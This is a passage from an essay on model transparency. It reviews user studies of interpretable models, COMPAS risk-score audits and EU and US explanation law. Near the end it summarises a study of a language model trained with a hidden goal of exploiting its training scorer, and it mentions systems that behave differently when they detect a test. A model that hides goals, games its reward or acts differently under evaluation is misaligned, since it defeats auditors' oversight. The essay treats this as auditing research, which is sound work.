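The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people could spot a mistake. They invented the final one, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000 dollars. With one bathroom it would have cost 816,000, so the two extra bathrooms added 700,000. A weight of 350,000 per bathroom works reasonably well for ordinary apartments, but neither model accounts for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

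People who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), though one might expect them to be more likely to object. People who had a model also priced the apartment higher, on average, than people who had none.

The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People who saw the weights made larger errors about the real price, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction. These results are hard to reconcile, since most estimates presumably lay between the two figures, where an estimate further from the real price is closer to the prediction.

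The later experiments changed the procedure but kept the three-bathroom apartment.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the model less (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | All prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes | People corrected the model less (p < 0.001) |
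| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own prices before hearing of a model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only; half the participants saw a warning | People corrected the model less without the warning (p < 0.001), no difference with it (p = 0.996) |

### Did the weights distract people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations for the results of the first two experiments. One is information overload, in which the numbers on the screen drew attention away from the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number that a person already has in mind. People who could see the weights were able to work out the model's high price, and that figure was still on the screen when they gave their own estimates. People who couldn't see the weights guessed that the model would predict less, apparently because they assumed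 it would allow for the odd layout, so their anchor was lower.

In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before the researchers mentioned a model. This made it possible to calculate the weight of advice,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|} ,$$

where $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $u_2$ is her final one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who moves from 800,000 to 1,000,000 dollars after seeing a prediction of 1,200,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average didn't differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.2). Nor did it matter whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a human expert.

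This time, seeing the weights did no harm on the unusual apartments. People who had already priced an apartment may have been more likely to notice its layout, and the anchor on their screen was their own first estimate.

A pilot for this experiment used a different order. Participants priced each apartment, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and moved on to the next. Those with the visible two-feature model soon gave first estimates closer to predictions they hadn't yet seen, probably because they had learned the weights and begun to use them. This helps if the model is good, but it also makes people less independent when they check the model for mistakes.

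In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction. Half of them saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and were asked to take this into account. Those who saw the warning corrected the model more, and among them, showing the weights made no significant difference.

The harm came back among people who saw no warning and had made no guess of their own, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole cause. Overload fits the results better, but nobody measured what participants looked at, and the two-feature model put only three numbers on the screen. Or the weights may have made the high price seem justified, since anyone could see that three bathrooms at 350,000 dollars each come to over a million. Before the first experiment, the researchers had acknowledged that people might follow a model more if they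 understood how it reached its predictions. The results with the warning don't show which explanation is right, because the warning practically invited people to depart from the model. They do show that people could correct the mistake once someone pointed out the layout.

### What would separate the two kinds of transparency?

People didn't rely on the visible two-feature model any better, even though it was simulatable and almost fully decomposable in Lipton's sense. A person can run it in four steps. Bathrooms and square feet are familiar, the weights are in dollars per bathroom and dollars per square foot, and the running total is in dollars. Only the constant, minus 260,000 dollars, is hard to interpret, because it would be the price of an apartment with no floor area.

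This is good evidence against assuming that a transparent model will improve people's judgment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only lay people, with one kind of model and in one subject area. Some participants may also have thought a model that ignored six of the eight facts was too crude to follow.

The experiments can't separate the effects of simulatability and decomposability, because hiding the weights removes both. Adding six features mostly affects simulatability, since it raises the number of steps from four to 16 while leaving each term in plain units. The parts may also be somewhat less intuitive, because the longer model gives the total number of rooms a negative weight. No participant saw a model that was easy to run but had meaningless parts.

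The researchers could easily make such a model by combining the two features into an index, equal to 0.35 for each bathroom plus 0.001 for each square foot. The predicted price in millions of dollars would be the index minus 0.26. A participant told that the three-bathroom apartment has an index of 1.776 could work out the price of 1.516 million with one subtraction. The predictions would be identical to those of the original model, but the index would hide how heavily bathrooms count. She would still see the ordinary facts about the apartment, so she would have the same chance of noticing its layout.

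The opposite case is a model with readable parts that is too long for a person to run, such as the earlier house-price model with 2,000 features or a large additive model. A full experiment would compare all four combinations of the two properties while keeping the predictions the same.

The test cases matter as much as the models. They should include enough errors to measure over-reliance, and two unusual apartments out of twelve are barely enough. Some errors should come from a single part that a knowledgeable reader could recognise as wrong, because readable parts can hardly help people catch errors that aren't visible in any part.

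Researchers would also need to check that each model had the intended effect on the reader. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* has participants predict an AI's decisions about a series of measurements, then describe in words the pattern they think it uses. A person may be able to predict the decisions without being able to describe the pattern. Virgolin and colleagues asked separate questions about running formulas and about how they behave, but their respondents had no prediction to accept or reject.

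Asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's prediction is the standard way to tell reliance from agreement. But in the third apartment experiment, this step may have removed the harm the researchers were studying. Experiments that include it could therefore make visible models look safer than they are for people who see the prediction straight away.

### Data scientists and additive models

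The closest evidence on readable parts comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), which studied data scientists who build models for a living. The researchers trained models on 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and planted typical data problems for the participants to find.

Six of the eleven data scientists in the first study used an additive model, with a plot of each feature's curve. The other five used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features, to examine a model made of many decision trees. The models were about equally accurate. Only the additive model was transparent, because SHAP produces post-hoc explanations.

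One planted problem was a crude fix for missing data. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the eleven participants questioned this. One who didn't, who was using the additive model, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
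| Data from 1994 might not suit present conditions | 10 |
| A few misclassified cases are a poor basis for improving the model | 8 |
| Missing ages replaced by 38 | 4 |
| Education included twice, as two features | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| The same kind of federal job listed under three names | 1 |

On average, each person found about 2.5 of the six problems, yet people rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Anyone with the additive model could see the error at 38 in the curve for age, but to recognize it as an error, they also had to be suspicious of the curve's strange shape.

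Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those with the additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly than those with SHAP. They were also more confident that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort. This supports the view that the parts of an additive model are easier to read than feature-importance scores. But the two groups saw different plots of different models, so the advantage may come partly from the design of the plots.

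About half of the participants in each group saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and among them, users of the additive model were more sceptical than users of SHAP. Yet few people in any group voiced suspicions, and the nonsensical explanations made no significant difference to whether people thought the model was ready for use. Of all participants, 18.3% gave it a low rating for readiness and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds thought it was ready.

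The survey also asked what the scores on the plots meant. For the curves and their SHAP equivalents, 1.9% of participants gave an accurate answer and another 7.5% a partly accurate one. About 43% merely repeated the axis label, and the rest misunderstood the scores. These figures combine the two tools, so they don't show how well people understood the additive model alone. Still, an additive model counts as decomposable because its curves have an intuitive explanation, and very few of these professionals could explain the scores they were reading. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes using mathematics to establish whether a model satisfies a formal constraint, and user studies to test whether a person can predict its behaviour or intervene on it correctly.

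One result suggests that reading the parts well improves judgment. People who read the plots more accurately gave the model lower ratings for readiness, which was sensible because it had been trained on faulty data. People with more machine learning experience also gave lower ratings. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a correlation can't show that reading the plots caused the caution. People who read plots carefully may be careful about deploying models anyway.

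*NODE-GAM* (2021) cites a 2019 study in which people discovered more patterns with an additive model than with a decision tree, even though a tree is much easier to run on a single case. The 2019 study is one of the few that compare a model with readable parts to one that is easy to calculate, but discovering patterns is a different task from deciding when to follow a prediction. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), seven data scientists used a tool to correct the curves of a loan model by hand, then answered questions about its usability. They could edit the parts, but the study doesn't show whether they made the right edits. Kaur et al. (2024) note that several studies have found that both practitioners and lay people misuse and over-trust interpretability tools.

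### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether seeing an additive model's curves changes what people do. In their preregistered experiment, 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. An additive model used the same six features they saw, such as temperature and time of day, and had an average error of about 80 bicycles. Around half the participants saw the model's six curves before starting.

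Some participants had to choose once, at the start, whether to use the model for all 20 predictions. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of the others (p = 0.72). The average error across the whole experiment was 108.8 bicycles with the curves and 115.9 without them (p = 0.09). Neither difference was statistically significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

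The small benefit from the curves may be real. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. They also note that they showed the curves before people made their choice and never checked whether anyone studied them.

But the experiment measured willingness to use a good model, and appropriate reliance also requires noticing when a model is wrong. Only 68 of the 280 participants beat the model overall, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions, so some people must have improved on its output. The analysis doesn't separate the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. The experiment also doesn't isolate decomposability. There were only six curves, so a patient participant could read one value from each and add them up. The curves therefore let people estimate the model's output as well as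 understand its parts.

Other recent experiments use written explanations instead of transparent models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two data sets. The condition affected how often people followed the AI's prediction (p = 0.03) but had no significant effect on the accuracy of their decisions (p = 0.44). People followed the AI somewhat less often when its explanations were meant to be highly persuasive than when they were meant to be moderately persuasive, perhaps because they found the highly persuasive ones unconvincing.

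*From Text to Trust* (2025) got better results with a system that selects which parts of a language model's analysis to show in each case. Its users made more accurate decisions about people's incomes and reoffending. In one comparison, they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations less often than people working alone made the same errors. The system succeeded by choosing what to show, and the text came from a language model, so the result provides little evidence about whether people benefit from a model whose own parts are readable.

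The review by Raees and Papangelis similarly reports, in its summary of common interventions, that explanations based on features or examples had no effect on appropriate reliance. Second opinions had positive effects, as did designs that make people think before they accept advice, which is consistent with the third apartment experiment. None of the listed interventions compares models whose parts have meanings with equally simple models whose parts don't.

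The choice of participants is another obstacle. They were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and about half of the studies list as a limitation the use of lay people or of tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. This matters more for decomposability than for simulatability, because anyone who can do arithmetic can run a short model, but only someone who knows the subject can tell that a part is wrong. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia has a reason to object, while a paid online participant may not.

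## Which kind of transparency does an audit need?

An auditor is usually better placed than a paid study participant to notice that part of a model is wrong, because she knows the subject, has days instead of minutes, and is looking for faults.

An audit is a check of a model against some standard, which a regulator, an outside expert or the developer's own staff can carry out. The table lists five quite different auditing jobs, with the kind of transparency that helps most in each and what the auditor has to get from elsewhere. A proxy is an input that stands in for another, as a postcode can for race.

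| Audit task | Transparency that helps most | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a score | Simulatability, or just the formula and a computer | The person's correct inputs |
| Finding a forbidden input or a proxy for one | Decomposability, especially of the inputs | Data on the people scored |
| Giving someone reasons she can contest | Meaningful inputs | Changes that would have altered the result |
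| Predicting failure in a new population | Decomposability | Knowledge of how that population differs |
| Finding unwanted behaviour that nobody has listed | Decomposability of the whole model | Wide-ranging tests of behaviour |

### Recomputing a score

People who can't recompute their own risk scores may be unable to get errors corrected. According to *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), an opinion article in The New York Times, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 because of a high score from COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found an error in one of the inputs. But the company that makes COMPAS treats the weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't show how the error had affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it. He returned to the board in 2017 with the same faulty score and won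 parole despite it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a score of 8 or more counts as high and that his was 9. If the wrong entry had added 2 points, his correct score would be 7, which isn't high. If it had added half a point, his correct score would be 8.5, which is still high. He could tell these cases apart only if he knew the entry's weight. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, also conclude from his case that letting people check their inputs isn't enough if the scoring method is secret.

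Of the five tasks, this one is closest to simulatability, though it doesn't strictly require it. An auditor with the formula and a computer can recompute a score from a model of any size. If a person can run the model by hand, a prisoner or his lawyer can also check the score without relying on anyone's software. Rodríguez's obstacle was the model's secrecy, not its length. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, says that the agencies using it already have full access to its variables and scoring. In their reply to critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues point out that the person being scored doesn't have this access.

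Length creates a different problem, because every extra input is another chance for a mistake. The COMPAS questionnaire collects 137 variables. Rudin and colleagues write that with over 100 questions, even a 1% error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form. That is too strong. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one among $n$ entries is

$$1 - 0.99^{n} ,$$

which is about 75% for 137 entries. About 40% of forms would have two or more errors. The score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the variables, which reduces the chance of an error to 23%, and a model with five inputs would have a 5% chance.

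A short model can still go badly wrong if its inputs are wrong. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone entered far too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The court released him before his trial, and he killed a bystander. When a model has few inputs, each tends to count for more, so a single typing error can do more damage. A simple formula makes such an error easier to find, but someone still has to compare the inputs with the records.

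Without the formula, outsiders can only guess why COMPAS gave a particular score. In data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and the lowest possible COMPAS score for violence. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. According to the company's guide, only the two age variables can lower a score. Rudin and colleagues argue that such results should therefore be impossible unless data was entered wrongly or left out, but they had no way to confirm this.

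### Finding a forbidden input or a proxy

Recomputing a score shows whether the arithmetic is right, but not whether the model should be using those inputs. To judge that, an auditor has to know what the inputs mean. For example, COMPAS asks defendants how hard it is for them to find a job above minimum wage compared with other people. Anyone who reads the question can see that it is partly a measure of poverty. If the input were labeled only x12, an auditor could recompute every score correctly without noticing this.

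The dispute over race in COMPAS shows how hard this task is for outsiders. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County. Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) reports its finding that, among people who committed no further crimes, African Americans were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been wrongly labelled high-risk. ProPublica also fitted a regression to the scores and concluded that being African American raised a person's score even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history.

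Rudin and colleagues think the regression went wrong because of how it handled age. The company's guide describes the score as a weighted sum, in which age and age at first arrest lower the total and measures such as past violence raise it. If so, the lowest score at each age should belong to people with no earlier record, and these lowest scores should lie on a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, they lie on a curve. The researchers estimate that the unscaled score for general reoffending falls by 0.56 between the ages of 20 and 30 but only by 0.21 between 50 and 60.

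The African Americans in the data had a median age of 27 at assessment, compared with 33 for white people. On the estimated curve, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 higher than a 33-year-old with the same record. ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age groups. If these two people fall in the same group, the regression treats them as the same age and may attribute the difference in their scores to race. In the same way, a weight in a sparse model can absorb the effect of a feature that the developer left out.

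After subtracting the age curve, Rudin and colleagues checked whether a person's race helped to predict the rest of the score. It helped very little. With one method, including race reduced the average error only from 0.533 to 0.524. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But they had none of the answers to the questions about work, education and drug use, and the criminal history variables explained surprisingly little of the rest of the score, so it may depend heavily on something they couldn't see. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

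Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description and that the guide was not the place to discuss transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the model does use a nonlinear function of age. If they are right, the published description of one part of the model was inaccurate, and both they and ProPublica had to work around it. An auditor with access to the actual age term could have settled the question quickly.

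Reading a model's parts isn't always enough for an audit, though. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for everyone else. The rule is transparent and doesn't use race. Yet its false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest whom it wrongly flags, was about 10% higher for African Americans than for white people, because more of them were young. An auditor can't find this difference by reading the rule. She has to apply it to data on real people, which she could do equally well with a black box.

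### A public formula and the decision around it

Rudin and colleagues argue from cases like these that courts should use only simple public models. One of their reasons is that secrecy doesn't improve accuracy, since several studies found that short models based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as complicated ones. They accept that intellectual property normally encourages companies to invest in research, but say that academics are willing to build these models without it.

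They also argue that a judge needs a readable score to account for what the score leaves out. Because COMPAS ignores the current charge, one man in the Florida data, charged with kidnapping but with no earlier crimes, received the lowest risk score, 1. A judge who knows how many points the model gives for age and for each past crime can estimate roughly how much a kidnapping charge, or a place in a drug treatment programme, should change the total. The score alone gives the judge no scale for that adjustment. This is an argument for decomposability more than for simulatability, because the judge needs to know what each part contributes but doesn't need to calculate the total.

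The argument also applies to judges. Rudin and colleagues note that removing COMPAS and leaving everything to a judge's discretion would replace one black box with another.

In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova agreed that transparency is fundamentally important but argued that a simple model with a public formula isn't enough. Algorithms in criminal justice mostly inform decisions rather than make them. The risk of reoffending is one consideration among several, and nobody has written down how to combine them, so an auditor who fully understands the score may still not understand the decision.

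New York's parole system offers some support for her point. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of hearings in which the board refused parole. In 85% of them, COMPAS had rated the person low risk for violence and arrest. The sample isn't representative and includes only refusals, so it can't show how much weight boards give to low scores in general. But publishing the COMPAS formula would not explain these refusals. In Rodríguez's case, by contrast, a high score counted against him.

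How far her point applies depends on how much the score affects the decision. ProPublica has reported on a Louisiana law that gives much of the parole board's power to a risk score called TIGER, which prevents thousands of prisoners from getting early release. The tool measures factors that a prisoner can't change and ignores efforts at rehabilitation. The score almost determines the decision, and an auditor can find what critics regard as its main fault just by reading the list of inputs.

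Chouldechova also warned that a simple formula may not make it easier to spot bias that comes from unrepresentative data. Rudin and colleagues replied that it would make this much easier in many real cases, and doubted that ProPublica would have written its article about a score known to depend only on age and criminal history. Their reply is more convincing about bias in the choice of inputs than about bias in the data. Suppose police arrest people in one neighbourhood twice as often for the same conduct. A model that adds a point for each arrest will overstate risk there, but its formula will look just as reasonable as it would if the police had treated everyone alike.

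Chouldechova cites studies, including one of a health insurance algorithm, in which very simple statistics revealed unfairness. Rudin and colleagues accept these examples but reply that readable models are useful for other reasons, such as catching typing errors and letting judges take account of outside information.

### Predicting failure in a new population

The pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because it had learned a real pattern in its data. Researchers found the fault by reading the model's asthma term and asking why it was there. Running the model by hand would only have reproduced the wrong advice, and testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would have seemed to confirm that advice.

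Lipton uses the case to illustrate how using a model can change the conditions that made it accurate. If hospitals used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would lose the aggressive treatment that had kept their death rate low, and the prediction would stop being true. In his similar example from credit scoring, a borrower lowers her debt ratio, one of the inputs, by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more than before. Her score improves, although she is no more able to repay. An auditor who can read the inputs can predict this, but so can borrowers. Making a model readable doesn't have this drawback when the inputs are things like age, which borrowers can't change.

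Duke Today also reports Rudin's warning that a model built on data from one state may do worse in another. In their reply to critics, Rudin and colleagues add that the relationship between age and crime has changed dramatically in many parts of the United States. If COMPAS assumes that risk always falls with age, as they suspect, it may now be wrong in those places. An official who could see the age curve could compare it with local arrest records at each age, while one who can only run the model has to wait for enough data on reoffending to find out that the scores are off.

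However, reading a part only helps if the auditor knows something about the new population that is missing from the model. A doctor recognised the asthma term as dangerous because she knew how hospitals treat asthma. Data from the new population can reveal faults that nobody would think to look for in the formula, so a careful auditor would both read the parts and test the model on that data.

### Reasons that a person can contest

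Lipton argues that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it makes claims that could be false and gives the person a way to change the decision if they are. "Your score was too low" fails both conditions. "We refused because our records show three missed payments" meets the first, since the applicant may be able to prove that she missed none, and it meets the second if the lender then has to reconsider.

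In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) explain why a model, even a simplified one, is often the wrong thing to give a customer who wants to know why she was refused and what would have changed the outcome. They compare simple models that approximate a black box to a do-it-yourself kit. A trained professional can use the kit to work out what would happen if the facts were different, but the customer would have to build the answer herself. Research in philosophy and psychology suggests that people asking "why" expect a selective answer that compares what happened with what might have happened instead. An approximation can also mislead someone who doesn't know where it stops being accurate, much as Newton's physics works for everyday engineering but fails at very small scales.

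The European Union's highest court reached a similar conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to in decisions of this kind. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, although the phone company had refused her.

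A Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose. The expert asked for:

- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so she could check that the information was accurate. Together, these items would let her, or someone helping her, recompute the score and compare it with other people's. In Lipton's terms, the expert asked for something close to simulatability.

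The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the GDPR, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However complex the calculation, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

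So instructions for running the model aren't enough. The required explanation is closer to decomposability, because it has to refer to data that the person recognises, but it doesn't meet Lipton's full definition, because the company doesn't have to explain every parameter and calculation. The suggested answer, that a certain change in the data would have reversed the result, doesn't require a transparent model. A developer can find such changes for a black box by altering one input at a time and running it again.

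The ruling leaves two questions partly open. The first is what happens when the formula is simple. The judgment refers to a "complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", and a list of five features with points beside them might itself be a concise explanation. The second is how the person can know that the explanation is true. The court treats the right to check one's own data separately, as part of the general right of access. If the company considers details of the method a trade secret, it has to give them to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. This is a sensible arrangement, because the customer gets reasons she can understand and an official with the formula can check that they match the calculation. But the ruling requires this official review only when a company claims that the information is secret or contains other people's data.

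### What other laws require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or assessing credit, transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. A company could meet much of this with good documentation and a reliable explanation method, so the article requires neither simulatability nor decomposability, though a decomposable model would make compliance easier.

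Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases certain decisions about them on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This partly answers Chouldechova's objection, because the right applies to the decision and not only to the score. If a parole board refused a prisoner with a low risk score, the prisoner would learn much more from an honest account of how much the score counted than from the formula.

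In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It also says a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

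This is the part of decomposability that concerns inputs, not parameters or calculations. The factors must have names that an applicant can understand, so a lender can't give "x12" as a reason. But the applicant isn't told whether a longer or shorter residence would have helped. She could probably guess that, but she might guess wrong about a feature like the number of open accounts. These rules entitle her to less than the EU ruling suggests, but they are strict about accuracy, so a lender using a black box needs an explanation method that reliably identifies the real reasons.

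None of these laws requires that a person be able to run the model by hand. They leave recomputation to courts and regulators, who can demand access to the model and run it on a computer.

### Auditing a system that nobody can run

The most capable general-purpose AI systems, often called frontier systems, are too large for any person to run by hand, and researchers can describe only some of their parts. An auditor who has the weights, the recorded input and the settings for any random choices can still rerun the system to check that a company's record of its output is genuine, but she would not learn why the system produced that output.

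The main alternative is to test behaviour, but tests have a statistical limit. An auditor who sends a system 10,000 requests and sees no harmful answers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below 3 in 10,000. If the system handles a million similar requests a day, that still allows up to 300 harmful answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. It does not cover behaviour that appears only in response to rare inputs, or a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

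In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tried to measure how much greater access to a model helps auditors. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. Three discovered it, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its answers, did not.

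The successful teams had the model's weights and its training data. They used sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful features inside the model, and they also tested its behaviour and searched the training data. This is good evidence that auditors do better with more than chat access to the model. It is weaker evidence that decomposability helps them, because the experiment didn't isolate the contribution of the features, and auditors can find a planted goal by searching the training data without understanding any part of the network. Four teams and one model are also a small sample.

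Legislators have so far concentrated on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report how far they involved outside evaluators. It doesn't require anyone to be able to work through a model's computation by hand or explain its parts, which is understandable because no developer of a frontier model could comply.

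### Would simulatable models have to be weaker?

One response would be to require models whose whole procedure a person can step through to reach the same decision. The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* argues that this would limit what AI can do, because such a model can be no better than a person. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to explore possible moves. A person who could simulate a strong program of this kind could also beat it.

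The argument is wrong about small models. In the apartment experiments, the two-feature model took four steps to run and was more accurate on average than the people using it. Training can find good weights that no person would have guessed, and anyone can then apply them by hand. The post is right, though, about tasks that need a lot of computation. Nobody has a language model of frontier ability that a person could run by hand in reasonable time, and requiring one would in effect ban these systems. Rudin's claim that interpretable models needn't lose accuracy doesn't contradict this, because her main evidence comes from structured data such as criminal and medical records.

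The post proposes a weaker standard, "theory simulatability". A person studies the algorithm for a few hours, gives back the materials, and then has to carry it out with a pen and blank paper, however long it takes. This requires them to understand the method and not just follow it. Tree search meets the standard because its rules are short enough to learn, but a neural network does not, because nobody can memorise its weights and most people who had studied them would have no idea what they do.

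Asking an auditor to describe part of a network from memory and predict its behavior is a useful test of whether she understands that part. An auditor who had studied the circuit that counts open brackets could describe how it averages them and predict that it would fail on long lists. She would pass the test for that circuit but not for the rest of the network.

The post also describes a compromise, in which training penalises a network if a short decision tree can't imitate it. According to the post, networks trained this way performed competitively and did much better than simple trees, but training took nearly twice as long. The tree still only approximates the network, so an auditor who relies on it has the problem Mittelstadt and colleagues describe. She needs to know where the approximation is wrong, and unwanted behaviour may well be there.

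### The case for reading some of the parts

Nobody can understand all the parts of a frontier system, but there is a reasonable case that understanding some of them helps an audit. In the bracket circuit, reading one part revealed a failure on inputs that the original tests didn't include. An auditor can also write new tests to check what she suspects from reading a part, so she doesn't have to trust her interpretation. If a feature seems to represent "this is a test", she can suppress it and see whether the system behaves worse.

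A partial description is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. In the best of the sparse networks described earlier, about 15% of the non-zero weights had a description that passed the strictest test. Suppose an auditor has reliable descriptions of 15% of a system's parts, and a dangerous behaviour depends on one part, which is equally likely to be any part of the system. The chance that she has described it is 15%. If the behaviour depends on five parts, chosen independently, the chance that she has described at least one is $1 - 0.85^5$, about 56%, but she might not recognise its significance without the other four. Her odds could be worse in a real system, because the parts that are hardest to describe may do the most complicated work.

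The descriptions can also be wrong, as with the animal feature that may stay inactive on passages about dogs. If the auditor looks for a feature representing deception and finds it inactive, the system may not be deceiving anyone, or the relevant activity may be in a feature she has labelled as something else.

A partial description may also persuade people of more than it supports. A regulator reading a developer's list of well-described features may be as easily satisfied as the data scientists who thought a model was ready for use despite nonsensical plots. The list would be more informative if it also gave the share of the network's computation that the features account for, the results on inputs the researchers hadn't used to write the descriptions, and any tests in which changing a feature failed to change the behaviour as predicted.
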